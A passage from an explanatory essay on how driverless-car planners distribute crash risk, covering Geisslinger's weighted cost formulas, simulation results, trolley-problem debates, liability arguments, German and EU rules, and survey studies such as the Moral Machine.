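- Maximin: J_M = (the greatest possible harm to anyone)^γ
- Responsibility: J_R = r₁R₁ + r₂R₂ + … + rₙRₙ

The total-risk cost is the utilitarian sum divided by the number of people, so that its size does not depend on how busy the road is. Geisslinger gives examples of how using any one cost alone can go wrong. A planner using only the total-risk cost would choose a 50% chance of the worst possible harm to one person over a 50% chance of harm at 0.6 to each of two people. A planner using only the equality cost would choose certain, maximum harm to both people over a 10% chance of very slight harm to one of them, because both face the same risk in the first option.

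The maximin cost ignores probability, so Harsanyi's objection about the flight to Chicago applies to it too. A very unlikely collision counts as much as a nearly certain one that would do the same harm. The other costs are small because they include probabilities, so the exponent γ (gamma), which is at least 1, shrinks the maximin cost to a similar size.

The responsibility cost reduces the weight the planner gives to the risk to people who helped create the danger. The size of the reduction depends on r, which runs from 0, for no responsibility, to just below 1. The planner calculates the area each road user could reach without breaking traffic rules, and treats a collision outside that area as their responsibility. Motor vehicles also get a small r however well they behave, because their weight and speed make them more dangerous. The researchers have not settled how large r should be for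 each offence, and they accept that software cannot distinguish a careless pedestrian from one fleeing danger.

The full formula is:

J = w_B × J_B + w_E × J_E + w_M × J_M − (w_B ÷ n) × J_R

Each w is a weight. The 2022 preprint repeats the total-risk cost where the responsibility cost should be, which would make the two cancel out, but its text makes the intended meaning clear. Geisslinger's dissertation corrects this and adds the division by n. Without that division, if there were three road users, anyone with an r above one-third would count negatively in the total-risk and responsibility costs combined, so the car could lower that combined cost by putting that person in more danger. With the division, someone with an r of 0.6 counts for 40% as much in the total-risk cost.

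### Choosing between two paths

Suppose a car carrying one passenger has to pass a cyclist and a pedestrian, and can take one of two paths. The probabilities in this example are much higher than in ordinary driving, to keep the numbers readable.

| Road user | Risk on path A | Risk on path B |
|---|---|---|
| Passenger | 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.010 | 0.10 × 0.3 = 0.030 |
| Cyclist | 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.010 | 0.05 × 0.6 = 0.030 |
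| Pedestrian | 0.10 × 0.7 = 0.070 | 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.040 |

If nobody is responsible for the danger, the other three costs are:

| Cost | Path A | Path B | Better path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total risk | 0.030 | 0.033 | A |
| Equality | 0.040 | 0.007 | B |
| Maximin, with γ = 1 | 0.700 | 0.800 | A |

Path A is slightly safer overall and its worst possible injury is less severe, but most of its risk falls on the pedestrian. With a weight of 1 on each cost, the planner's choice depends on the exponent:

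| γ | Cost of path A | Cost of path B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.770 | 0.840 | A |
| 10 | 0.098 | 0.147 | A |
| 15 | 0.0747 | 0.0752 | A |
| 16 | 0.0733 | 0.0681 | B |
| 20 | 0.071 | 0.052 | B |

As γ rises, the maximin cost shrinks until the equality cost outweighs it. An engineer might adjust γ just to make the two costs similar in size, but the value chosen determines whether the pedestrian's risk is 0.07 or 0.04.

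Responsibility can reverse the choice again. If γ is 16 and the pedestrian has stepped out against a red light, an r of 0.6 makes the planner choose path A again, which is more dangerous for the pedestrian. A maximum acceptable risk of 0.05 per person would rule out path A before the planner compared the paths.

### Weights from a survey, and the results

Geisslinger used an online survey to estimate the weights. Each of its nine questions described two options for two anonymous people, with a probability and a level of harm for each person. Geisslinger excluded anyone who answered a question in under two seconds, which left 247 participants. On average, their answers implied weights of 53% for total risk, 12% for equality and 35% for maximin. For 81% of participants, some set of weights fitted all nine of their answers, compared with about 7% for random answers, so these three factors describe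 participants' views fairly well.

The participants were mostly German, and 80% were men. Geisslinger also notes that their average is a compromise, not a consensus. The questions used the greatest harm itself as the maximin cost, which is equivalent to setting γ to 1. If an engineer then raises γ in the planner, the 35% weight applies to a much smaller number than the one people had in mind. With the survey's weights, the choice in the example switches from A to B when γ is between 22 and 23.

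Geisslinger and colleagues first tested the planner in 2,000 simulated traffic scenarios, with equal weights and without the responsibility cost. They compared it with a selfish planner, which minimised only the car's own risk, and a standard one that left risk out of its costs. Among the 100 highest risks under each planner, theirs put vulnerable road users at much less risk than the selfish planner did, while the car's own risk was similar. In the simulated crashes, however, harm to everyone outside the car was about the same under both.

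The dissertation repeats the test with the survey's weights and also tries each cost separately. The table gives the total harm from all the simulated crashes, with each person's harm between 0 and 1. The column for other vehicles is the harm to everyone outside the car minus the harm to vulnerable road users.

| Planner minimises | The car itself | Vulnerable road users | Other vehicles | Total |
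|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total risk only | 9.32 | 1.58 | 4.00 | 14.90 |
| Equality only | 14.74 | 0.89 | 4.61 | 20.24 |
| Maximin only | 16.26 | 5.10 | 6.55 | 27.91 |
| All three, survey weights | 9.48 | 1.50 | 4.23 | 15.21 |
| Its own risk only | 8.97 | 3.41 | 3.16 | 15.54 |
| No risk cost | 12.30 | 7.75 | 8.63 | 28.68 |

The maximin planner did badly even for pedestrians and cyclists, whom one might expect it to protect. They suffered more harm under it than under the selfish planner, presumably because it avoided terrible but unlikely collisions by accepting a greater risk of likelier ones. The equality planner protected them best, but harm to the car was more than 50% higher than under the total-risk planner.

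The planner that used the survey's weights cut harm to vulnerable road users by more than half compared with the selfish planner. Harm to the car rose by 0.51 and harm in other vehicles by 1.07. Total harm differed by only 0.33 between the two planners, which a single bad crash could account for. The scenarios were deliberately difficult, so these figures can't be used to predict crash rates on real roads.

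Geisslinger found that the selfish planner and the combined one usually chose very similar paths, and that the differences in harm appeared only in totals over many drives. An evaluator therefore can't tell how a car distributes risk from a few test rides.

### Objections to the mixture

*Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms* (Kirchmair and Paulo, 2023) criticised the planner in the journal that had published it. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues, 2026) summarises the criticism as being that the planner uses some ethical principles out of context and that the principles can directly oppose each other.

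The maximin cost can certainly be criticized for taking Rawls's rule out of context. Rawls meant it for a society's institutions, but the planner applies it to the worst injury anyone could suffer in the next two seconds, which may be very unlikely.

The principles do conflict, as paths A and B show, but this is less damaging. Geisslinger combines several principles because each gives unacceptable answers when used alone. That is a sensible reply, but it means that the weights and the exponent largely determine the planner's moral choices. In their later book, the critics Paulo and Kirchmair leave those choices to the public. According to *Enter Technico*, Hölzer's (2025) review of the book, they believe that "we the people have to decide who to save".

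### Whose estimate of the risk

Tolksdorf and colleagues object that the 2022 planner assesses risk only from the car's point of view. Two road users can face different risks from the same manoeuvre because one would be hurt more, or because one knows less about what the other will do. For example, a driver with an overtaking car in their blind spot has much less information about that car's next move than the car itself has. They say the planner accounts for neither difference. This criticism is right about knowledge but unfair about injuries, since the planner's harm formula gives a pedestrian and a car very different values.

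One research team built a planner that can minimise risk from three perspectives. The egoistic version uses the car's uncertainty about other road users and the severity of a collision for the car. The altruistic version uses the other road users' uncertainty about the car and the severity for them. The collective version averages the two. The team ran the planner in 683 simulated scenarios of turning at junctions, merging and highway driving. They set the other road users' uncertainty by hand at low, moderate or high, because nobody yet has a good model of what other drivers expect a driverless car to do.

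Compared with the egoistic version, the collective version increased the car's risk by 7.5% to 8.7% but reduced the risk to each of the other road users by 8.4% to 22.3%. The altruistic version had the worst overall results because it put the car in much more danger without consistently protecting others any better.

The collective version gave up very little progress. At the junctions, the collective and egoistic versions both travelled an average of about 52 metres per scenario, while the altruistic one travelled 46 metres when others were most uncertain about it. In one merging scenario, the collective version merged into a narrow gap when the other drivers could easily predict its path, but slowed down and waited for a larger gap when they could not.

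These percentages measure estimated risk, not crashes. The planner was minimising the same estimates, so the reduction in other people's risk was expected. The more useful finding is how little the car's own risk rose, although that depends on uncertainty levels the researchers chose.

### Learning to keep risk down

Li and Okhrin (2025), in *Learning to Drive Ethically*, use the same harm formula and the total-risk, equality and maximin costs to train a driving program by reinforcement learning. The program, EthicAR, earns reward for making progress at a suitable speed and loses it for crashes and jerky driving. It also has a limit on its expected risk cost over a whole drive. During training, it maximises:

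reward − λ × (risk cost − limit)

This λ adjusts during training and rises when the program exceeds its limit, unlike the fixed aversion to harm in the formula of Richens and colleagues. Dangerous moments are rare in ordinary traffic, so the training method replays them more often than uneventful ones.

Li and Okhrin trained EthicAR on 1,300 scenarios recorded by Waymo, a driverless-taxi company, and tested it on 75 others. They also trained a selfish version, which counted only the risk to the car, and a standard program with no risk cost. These are the average risks under the strictest limit:

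| Version | Risk to the car | Risk to others |
|---|---|---|
| Standard program | 0.082 | 0.398 |
| EthicAR, selfish | 0.041 | 0.099 |
| EthicAR, everyone's risk | 0.029 | 0.071 |

Even the selfish version made other people much safer than the standard program did, since avoiding a collision usually helps both sides. The version that counted everyone's risk protected others even better. It also protected the car better under two of the three limits Li and Okhrin tried, but the selfish version was safer for the car under the loosest limit. The results varied so much that the gap between 0.099 and 0.071 is only weak evidence.

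A trained program is harder to inspect than a planner with an explicit formula. In the planner of Geisslinger and colleagues, an engineer can look up the cost of every path to see why the car chose one over another. EthicAR learned its compromises during training, so changing them means retraining it. Geisslinger argues that requiring companies to disclose how their cars make decisions would work only if people can interpret the software, which counts against using neural networks for this task. A limit on expected cost over a whole drive also allows one very risky moment if the rest of the drive is calm enough, whereas the earlier planner checks the risk of each path before taking it.

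### Traffic that does not react

In both Geisslinger's and Tolksdorf's simulations, the other road users follow fixed tracks, so they do not brake if the car pulls out or steer around it if it stops. This makes planners easy to compare, because they all face the same traffic, but it can make caution look dangerous. In one of Geisslinger's scenarios, the car has to turn left between two oncoming vehicles because the vehicle behind will hit it if it waits.

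The same problem distorts the tests of the maximum acceptable risk. With the survey's weights and no limit, total harm was 15.21. A limit of one in 100,000 reduced it to 12.00, but a stricter limit of one in a million raised it to 12.73. Geisslinger suggests that slowing down or stopping could cause crashes in traffic that never reacts. On a real road, most drivers would brake, so the stricter limit might be safer.

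Tests with fixed traffic also can't show whether the responsibility cost works, because only the car can act to avoid a collision. Geisslinger and colleagues hope this cost will discourage pedestrians from stepping out in front of driverless cars that they know will stop. Whether it does depends on how pedestrians respond to the cars over months or years. Few people seem likely to notice that a planner's formula gives their safety slightly less weight, let alone change how they cross the road because of it.

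These simulations also cannot show whether considerate driving makes traffic safer by surprising people less. When Tolksdorf and colleagues raise a driver's uncertainty about the car, the car changes its behaviour but the driver follows the same track. A real driver startled by a car in the blind spot might swerve into the next lane and hit someone else. Geisslinger's planner would also leave out that danger, because it counts only collisions involving the car itself.

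## What harm minimisation requires when a crash cannot be avoided

A planner that compares paths ten times a second will very occasionally find that every path left to it ends in a collision. Suppose a driverless car comes round a bend too fast to stop. Three pedestrians are in its lane, a cyclist is to the left, and to the right is a wall that would stop the car at some danger to its passenger. All the car can still affect is who faces the collision. With invented numbers, the options look like this:

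| Manoeuvre | People at risk | Chance of death for each | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brake in lane | 3 pedestrians | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Swerve left | 1 cyclist | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Swerve right | 1 passenger | 0.10 | 0.10 |

A car that minimises expected deaths would hit the wall. If there were no wall, it would swerve towards the cyclist, because that would cause slightly fewer expected deaths than staying in its lane. But if keeping straight let the car brake harder and lowered each pedestrian's chance of dying to 0.15, expected deaths among the three pedestrians would fall to 0.45, and the car should stay in its lane even though it would hit three people instead of one.

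### The trolley problem

The case is based on a 1967 article by the Oxford philosopher Philippa Foot. She imagined the driver of a runaway tram who can only steer from one narrow track to another, with five men working on the first and one on the second. Foot thought it permissible to steer towards the one, because our duties not to harm people are stronger than our duties to help them. The driver will kill somebody on either track, so the choice is between breaking the duty not to kill five times and breaking it once. A surgeon who kills a healthy person to save five dying patients, however, breaks that duty only to fulfil the weaker duty to help.

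About ten years later, the American philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson replaced the driver with a bystander who can switch the points. A bystander who does nothing kills nobody, so on Foot's account they should let the five die. But after asking several colleagues, Thomson thought most people would say the bystander may switch the points. Most people think it is wrong to push a heavy man off a bridge to stop the tram, although one person dies and five live in both cases. Thomson called the difficulty of explaining this difference the trolley problem.

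Philosophers use the trolley problem to explain answers they already assume are right, so it is a poor source of instructions for cars. *How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars* (Kirchmair, 2023) makes this point and discusses two German cases older than Foot's. In 1915, the jurist Josef Kohler described a driver who can't stop in time but can steer, with people ahead and on both sides. In 1951, Hans Welzel described a railway official who diverts a runaway goods wagon away from a full passenger train and kills three workers. Both asked whether a court should punish the person afterwards, and both thought it should not. A carmaker instead has to decide what a car should do in a crash, and it decides in advance, for thousands of cars, with plenty of time to think.

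### The argument in steps

The case for minimising expected harm runs as follows:

1. Every manoeuvre still open to the car exposes somebody to harm.
2. The same harm is equally bad whoever suffers it.
3. Harms to different people add up, once each is multiplied by its probability.
4. Nothing except expected harm makes one of these manoeuvres better than another.
5. Designers should have the car make the best manoeuvre available.
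6. So they should have it make the manoeuvre with the least expected harm.

The sixth line follows from the first five. The first only describes the situation, so critics have to dispute one of lines two to five.

### The motorcyclist with a helmet

The transport researcher Noah Goodall and the philosopher Patrick Lin have discussed a car that must hit one of two motorcyclists, only one of whom is wearing a helmet. Suppose the helmeted rider would have a 40% chance of dying if hit, and the other rider a 60% chance. A car that minimises harm would hit the helmeted rider, who would then be worse off for having worn a helmet.

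A consequentialist can reply that the designers are choosing a rule for many crashes, and that a rule that punished helmets would discourage people from wearing them. This is correct in principle, but the effect would be tiny. Suppose that, of every 100,000 riders of each kind, 100 have a serious ordinary crash each year and one more meets this dilemma:

| Rider | Deaths in ordinary crashes | Deaths in the dilemma | Total |
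|---|---|---|---|
| With helmet | 40 | 0.4 | 40.4 |
| Without helmet | 60 | 0 | 60 |

Only a rider who was very bad at arithmetic would take the helmet off.

A car that ignored helmets and hit either rider with equal probability would kill an average of 0.5 people per dilemma, compared with 0.4 if it always hit the rider wearing a helmet. That is one extra death in every ten such crashes. But riders could regard the rule as fair, and the car's cameras would not have to recognise helmets at 50 km/h. Geisslinger and colleagues' planner already ignores helmets, since its harm formula has no term for them. Someone who counts only deaths can't appeal to fairness, though, and would want the car to look for helmets as soon as its cameras were good enough.

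### Treating people as interchangeable

Taurek's objection to adding up harms applies here too: when three people die, no one person suffers all three losses. A similar idea has constitutional force in Germany, where the Federal Constitutional Court ruled in 2006 against a law that would have let the state shoot down a hijacked airliner. The court reasoned that sacrificing the innocent people on board would treat them as mere instruments for saving others.

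The German Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017) reasoned that, despite this ruling, software could minimise the number of victims if doing so reduced the risk to every road user equally. Everyone would then have reason to want the software before knowing who would be harmed. The Commission compares this to compulsory vaccination, which lowers everyone's risk but harms a few people whom nobody can identify beforehand. TUM's *World's first ethical guidelines for automated driving*, an interview about the Commission's work, says the hijacked plane is different because it contains real people whom we can identify.

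Not knowing the victims' names can't matter much by itself. Norcross's law ordering the execution of two people chosen by lot is no better than one that names them. Whether everyone's risk falls matters far more, and that depends on who is usually in the road and who is usually on the pavement. Suppose a city of a million people has ten unavoidable crashes a year, each with three people in the road and one on the pavement, and every collision is fatal. Cars would kill 30 people a year if they stayed in their lane and ten if they swerved.

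| City | Residents | Yearly risk if cars stay in lane | Yearly risk if cars swerve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone walks in both places equally | All | 30 in a million | 10 in a million |
| Half walk only in the road, half only on the pavement | Road walkers | 60 in a million | 0 |
| | Pavement walkers | 0 | 20 in a million |

In the first city, swerving passes the Commission's test. In the second, it saves as many lives but moves the danger to people who were safe before. A consequentialist who counts only deaths sees no difference between the cities. Real cities are probably closer to the first, since nearly everyone crosses roads, but people who always wait for the green light have some reason to complain.

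It is also hard to compare harms of very different sizes. In *Who Should Bear the Risk When Self-Driving Vehicles Crash?*, Kauppinen imagines a driver who must either risk permanently damaging a cyclist's arm or start a rock slide that will crush a thousand parked cars. Like Voorhoeve, Kauppinen limits when many small harms can together outweigh a serious one, so he would have the driver start the rock slide, however large the repair bill. He suggests that a car could sort harms into about five classes, from death down to damaged property, and deal with the worst class first.

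Minimising the risk of death before considering injuries avoids having to decide how many broken legs are as bad as a death. But a car following this rule would accept the certain paralysis of three people to lower one person's chance of dying from 3% to 2%, unless its designers treated both chances as negligible. Minimising a weighted sum of expected deaths and injuries would give a more sensible answer, but someone would have to choose the weights.

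### Who created the danger

Kauppinen mainly objects to the claim that only expected harm matters. In a case called Reckless, three students racing home from a party jump over a wall in front of Ricky's truck. Ricky can miss them only by steering onto the footpath, where Sven is walking back to work. Minimising deaths would mean hitting Sven. Kauppinen thinks this would be wrong, because the students, not Sven, created the danger. They don't deserve to die, but they have lost the right not to bear this risk. Philosophers call this being "liable" to harm.

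In a second case, three marathon runners follow a misleading sign and jump over a barrier in front of a car, correctly believing that the official route is closed to traffic. They look much like the students, but for Kauppinen, people become liable only if they could have known that their action created a significant risk, had a reasonable alternative and acted voluntarily. The runners could not have known of the risk, so the driver should save the three of them and steer towards the one pedestrian. Students running from a terrorist attack would not be liable either, because they would have no reasonable alternative.

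Kauppinen suggests how a rule consequentialist could reach the same verdicts. If people accepted a moral code that ignored responsibility, they would have less reason to avoid creating dangers, and more people would get hurt overall. The argument's weakness is that people already have an excellent reason not to jump in front of a truck. Students who ignored the truck seem unlikely to have been stopped by a rule in its software.

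A consequentialist has better arguments for protecting Sven. People can walk on a pavement without watching every vehicle only because vehicles stay off it, and they would lose that safety if cars mounted the kerb whenever doing so would harm fewer people. If cars always spared the larger group, three friends could also step into the road together and shift the danger to anyone walking alone.

Even if Kauppinen's principle is right, it would be hard for a car to apply. A camera would record three men jumping over a barrier in both cases. The planner of Geisslinger and colleagues assigns responsibility by traffic rules, so it would probably treat the lost runners like the students. Kauppinen accepts that cars cannot yet tell what people are thinking, and suggests having human drivers take over in crowded areas, although this would probably cause more accidents overall. Those extra accidents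 are a serious drawback, given that the driver would have only a fraction of a second to judge the situation. In the marathon case, the driver recognises the runners partly because he knows about the race, and a car could look that up too.

A simpler rule would forbid the car to leave the road for the pavement. This would protect Sven without requiring the car to infer what anyone is thinking, but following it in the marathon case would kill three people to save one. Dietmar Hübner and Lucie White defend a similar constraint, using the literature on the trolley problem to argue that harm minimisation needs an exception for people who are not involved in the impending crash. A rule consequentialist could agree with them if cars that swerved onto pavements often hit people their sensors had missed.

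### Passenger against pedestrian

Suppose Jerry's well-maintained driverless car goes out of control through freak circumstances and heads for Janey, who is sunbathing in a park. The car can hit her or take Jerry into a ravine. The risk of death is the same either way, so harm minimisation does not favour either option. Kauppinen argues that the car should choose the ravine, because Jerry chose to use a machine that he knew might endanger others, while Janey was only sunbathing.

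A human driver in the same position might be allowed to save herself, since requiring her to drive into a ravine would arguably ask too much. The programmer can't use this excuse because the programmer's life is not at stake. But Jerry was careful, so his liability is low, and ideally he and Janey would share the burden. A death can't be divided between them, so Kauppinen suggests a lottery in which the car might take the ravine with probability 4/5 and hit Janey with probability 1/5.

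The philosophers Alexander Hevelke and Julian Nida-Rümelin object that someone whose driverless car crashes did nothing that other users don't do, and was only unlucky. Kauppinen replies that this shows the user is not to blame, but not that someone else should bear the harm from the user's bad luck. This reply works well for a car's owner, but less well for a passenger in a driverless taxi, because the company that profits from the risk is not in the vehicle. A child passenger did not choose to ride, and a blind passenger may have had no reasonable alternative.

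The Ethics Commission was much more reluctant to sacrifice the passenger. It considered a car on a hillside road that must either hit several children or drive over the cliff, and worried about the state prescribing a "correct" answer. It concluded that nobody should have to give up their life for others merely because they are in a car. But it also held that people involved in creating traffic risks must not sacrifice people who are not. These two principles are hard to combine in Jerry's case, because the car would sacrifice him by driving into the ravine and Janey by driving into the park.

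Harm minimisation gives passengers and pedestrians equal weight. This rarely requires sacrificing a passenger, because the car's body protects the people inside. A consequentialist might still favour passengers if doing so persuaded more people to give up driving. Suppose human drivers kill 100 people a year in a city, and switching everyone to driverless cars would reduce this to 20 if the cars treated all lives equally, or 22 if they put their passengers first.

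| Cars on offer | Residents who switch | Deaths a year |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weight | All | 20 |
| Equal weight | Half | 60 |
| Passengers first | All | 22 |

If the equal weighting led more than one resident in 40 to refuse to switch, putting passengers first would save more lives. With these numbers, a consequentialist should accept slightly less fairness in exchange for much greater safety, although the result depends on how many people would actually refuse.

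The same reasoning suits companies that want to sell protection to their customers. *Autonomous Vehicles Business Ethics and Risk Distribution in Hybrid Traffic* (2020) doubts that firms would comply with ethical limits that reduced their profits, since they usually base decisions on what consumers want. A law that bound every manufacturer would at least stop customers from switching to a less scrupulous rival, though they could still keep driving manually.

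### Whether such cases matter

Kauppinen reports several objections from critics who think that trolley cases misdescribe the problem. Goodall, and separately Nyholm and Smids, observe that the outcome of each choice is certain in a trolley case, whereas the outcomes of a real car's choices are only probable. Nyholm and Smids add that programmers set a general policy in advance, while the person at the switch reacts to a single emergency. Himmelreich objects that trolley cases are about personal morality, whereas regulating cars requires political choices.

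These are good reasons to restate the question, but they don't remove it. The table at the start of this section already uses probabilities, and a policy for a million cars still has to specify how they treat the cyclist. Goodall prefers to treat the subject as risk management, which also requires deciding how much risk to move from one person to another.

Rarity is a better reason to spend less time on these cases. Brad Templeton, who worked on Google's driverless-car project, calls them "ridiculously rare" in *Trolleys, Risk and Consequences*. He estimates that people drive about ten trillion miles a year, with one death for every ten million miles, or a million deaths a year. If one mile in a billion produced a true dilemma, and a bad rule led to one extra death each time, 10,000 more people would die each year. That would be terrible, but only 1% of road deaths.

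Templeton's solution to the trolley problem is to fix the brakes. Slowing down earlier can also prevent a crash. Suppose a pedestrian steps out 8 metres in front of a car that immediately brakes at 8 metres per second squared. At 50 km/h, the car needs 12 metres to stop and hits the pedestrian at 29 km/h. At 40 km/h, it stops about 30 centimetres short. The Ethics Commission likewise asks designers to prevent dilemmas, with better sensors and brakes, defensive driving, warnings to people at risk, and limits on where the cars may go. A consequentialist should agree, because considering only the last second before a crash leaves out most of the harm that a car could avoid.

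Geoff Keeling has defended trolley cases against the common claims that they are irrelevant to automated vehicles. I think they are useful for testing principles, though I'd be cautious about treating them as forecasts. A vehicle's planning software trades one person's risk against another's even on ordinary trips. If a principle leads to an intolerable result when the risks are large and obvious, engineers have reason to worry about using it when the risks are too small to notice.

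### The German and European rules

Two of the Ethics Commission's 20 rules deal directly with dilemmas. In rule 8, the commission concludes that a choice between one life and another depends too much on the situation to be standardised, or programmed in a way that is ethically beyond question. A human driver who killed one person to save several would act unlawfully under German law, but not necessarily culpably. A court can judge the driver's culpability afterwards, when it knows the circumstances, but a programmer can't readily turn that judgement into an instruction.

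Rule 9 strictly forbids choosing between victims by age, gender, or physical or mental constitution. It also forbids offsetting victims against one another, but accepts that general programming to reduce the number of injuries "may be justifiable". People involved in creating traffic risks must not sacrifice people who are not involved.

The Commission could not agree on where reducing injuries ends and offsetting victims against one another begins, and it asked for more research. It rejected sacrificing one person to save several, even in an emergency. But if several people were already in immediate danger, it found it reasonable to choose the course that would kill the fewest. So a car about to hit a group in its lane could perhaps steer towards the edge of the group, where it would hit fewer people, but not towards someone on the pavement.

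The Autonomous Driving Act of 2021 put only some of this into law. Section 1e, as worded in the government's bill (*Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes*, 2021), requires a driverless car to have an accident-avoidance system designed to avoid and reduce damage. If damage to one thing or another is unavoidable, the system must give the highest priority to protecting human life. If every option endangers someone's life, it must not weight the lives by personal characteristics. Kirchmair points out that the Act neither generally bans offsetting victims nor requires saving the larger number.

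A German decree of 2022 added a rule for cases where a driverless car can protect its occupants' lives only by endangering other people. The car must not give those people less protection than its occupants. The rule came after a Mercedes representative had said that the company's driverless cars would put the people inside first. It falls short of Kauppinen's view, since it does not require the car to drive into a ravine to spare the people outside.

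An expert group appointed by the European Commission reported on the ethics of driverless cars in 2020. According to Kirchmair, the group declined to offer a concrete solution to every dilemma and wanted the public to help find solutions. Binding EU rules for approving fully automated vehicles followed in 2022.

| Question | German guidelines, 2017 | German law, 2021–22 | EU rules, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
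| May a car reduce the number of people injured? | Possibly, by general programming | It must reduce damage, with no rule on trading lives | It must minimise risks, with no rule on trading lives |
| May it choose by age or sex? | No | No | No |
| May it put passengers before people outside? | It must not sacrifice uninvolved people | No | No |

The ban on choosing by age conflicts with some ways of measuring harm. A car that minimised deaths could obey it, but one that minimised lost years of life would steer towards a ninety-year-old to spare a child. It is less clear whether a car may choose by helmet use. A helmet is not part of anyone's constitution, and the EU rules also direct designers to consider how vulnerable road users are, which might seem to favour protecting a rider without a helmet. The sensible reading is probably that a car may treat a pedestrian as more vulnerable than someone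 in a lorry, but may not compare the frailty of two pedestrians.

Kirchmair criticises the German Act for letting manufacturers decide whether a car saves the larger or the smaller group. If a car is heading towards five people, can only swerve into one other person, and kills anyone it hits, then always staying on course kills five, choosing a path at random kills three on average, and minimising deaths kills one. Kirchmair argues that the state's duty to protect life under the European Convention on Human Rights might favour saving the larger group, but accepts that only the European Court of Human Rights could settle the question, which it has not yet decided.

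The rules do not yet apply to many vehicles. *Autonomes Fahren* (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, 2026), a paper by the German parliament's research service, reports that driverless cars may operate only in approved areas and that EU type approval covers only small series of up to 1,500 vehicles. A government bill introduced in 2026 would replace the term "highly or fully automated driving" with "automated driving". The change affects cars that still need a driver and does not resolve the dilemmas of unavoidable crashes.

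### Developers and real crashes

Templeton writes that programmers and companies would much rather let lawmakers decide and follow the law than write moral algorithms themselves. Kirchmair finds that carmakers work on safety, including in some extreme situations, but not on moral dilemmas. The Mercedes remark was unusual in giving a direct answer, and the reaction to it may help explain why companies prefer not to give one.

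The best-known death involving a driverless test car occurred in March 2018, when an Uber vehicle killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed an otherwise empty road in Tempe, Arizona. *Trolleys, Risk and Consequences* describes how the system failed to detect her when it should have, then failed to act when it did. The safety driver, whose job was to brake in such cases, was allegedly watching a television show on her phone. The crash posed no dilemma, because there was nobody else for the car to hit and it had plenty of time to stop if the software or the driver had noticed her.

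It is hard to establish whether any other crash has been a true dilemma, because a crash report shows whom the car hit but not whom it would have hit on every other path. The German federal government's bill requires the owner of a driverless car to store data from accidents and near misses, including position, speed and acceleration. The required data do not include the paths that the planner rejected, so an investigator could learn the car's exact speed and still not know whether it had a less harmful path.

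## What people and language models choose in crash dilemmas

Researchers can describe a crash with two possible outcomes and ask people to choose between them, whereas crash records may not show which paths a car rejected. People's answers are relevant to questions that the German and European rules leave open, such as whether a car should save the larger group.

### Cars people approve of and cars they would buy

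*The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2015) reports six online surveys with a total of 1,928 US residents. In the first, 76% thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. Approval depended heavily on how many pedestrians the sacrifice would save, and only 23% approved when it would save one.

The participants were much less keen to own such a car. In one survey, they imagined riding with a relative and rated, on a scale up to 100, how likely they were to buy each kind of car. The median was 50 for a car that always protected its passengers and 19 for one that minimised deaths. In another, they divided 100 points among several kinds of software. Software that would kill the passenger to save ten people received a median of 50 points for morality and 50 for use in other people's cars, but only 33 for a car they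 would buy themselves.

Bonnefon and colleagues call this a social dilemma. People seem to agree that everyone would be better off if all cars minimised deaths, but each person has a reason to ride in one that doesn't. A law could require all cars to minimise deaths, but participants on average opposed one. The median likelihood of buying a driverless car was 59 without such a law and 21 with it.

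Such a law could lead to more deaths in the previous section's imaginary city. There, a complete switch to driverless cars would cut deaths from 100 a year to 20 if the cars weighted everyone equally, or to 22 if they put passengers first. If 59% of residents switched to passenger-first cars, 54 people would die each year, compared with 83 if only 21% switched to equal-weight cars.

These figures are median ratings, so they don't predict what share of people would buy such a car. Bonnefon and colleagues also warn that the gap reflects opinion at the very start of a new public issue and may not last. Someone who hails a driverless taxi doesn't choose its software and may never think about it.

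How people imagine the crash could also matter, as Martin, Kusev and colleagues argued in a 2017 commentary, *The Social Dilemma of Autonomous Vehicles*. According to the summary in *Moral Judgements on the Actions of Self-Driving Cars and Human Drivers*, the conflict might disappear if people considered each crash as both a passenger and a pedestrian. It is reasonable to ask this of car buyers, since they are pedestrians for part of most days.

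### The Moral Machine

The largest survey of this kind was a website called the Moral Machine. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) used it to collect 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. In each session, users saw 13 crashes involving a driverless car with failed brakes and chose between two outcomes for each. The crashes varied in nine ways: humans or pets, more lives or fewer, young or old, crossing legally or illegally, high status or low, fit or unfit, women or men, pedestrians or passengers, and swerving or staying on course.

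For each factor, Awad and colleagues calculated a gap:

gap = probability that users spare one kind of character − probability that they spare the opposite kind

The gap for age was 0.49, which means users choosing between young and old spared the young about 75% of the time. The other two strongest preferences were for humans over pets and for larger groups. Users also favoured people of high status, with a gap of about 0.3, and had weaker preferences for fit people, women and pedestrians.

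Awad and colleagues sorted 130 countries into three clusters by how similar their answers were. The Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe, the Eastern cluster includes Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and the Southern cluster consists mainly of Latin America, France and places with French influence. The preference for sparing the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster. The Southern cluster had a weaker preference for sparing humans over pets and a stronger preference for sparing women.

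Users in countries with greater economic inequality favoured high-status characters more strongly. If people learn this preference by living in an unequal society, a car that copied their choices would add to the inequality. Overall, users spared criminals less often than dogs, a choice Noah Goodall calls unethical in Scientific American's *Survey Polls the World*.

With nearly 40 million decisions, random error is negligible, but the sample is still limited to people who chose to take part. Awad and colleagues say their users are arguably similar to the internet-connected, tech-savvy people who are interested in driverless cars, and that policymakers should not treat the data as conclusive evidence of what societies want.

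### Changing the question

The Moral Machine made users choose a group to kill in every crash. Bigman and Gray (2020) argue in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* that this format made users appear to want people treated unequally. When they let participants ask for equal treatment, most did.

Suppose 100 people would all save a child over a pensioner if they had to choose, but 80 of them think cars should ignore age. In a forced choice, all 100 would pick the child. If the question also offered equal treatment as an option, as Bigman and Gray's does, only 20 would. Both results would be accurate, but Bigman and Gray's format is more useful to lawmakers because it shows which rule people want cars to follow.

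After a session, Moral Machine users could ask for equal treatment on each of the nine factors by setting its slider to the midpoint. Awad and colleagues left the slider answers out of their original analysis.

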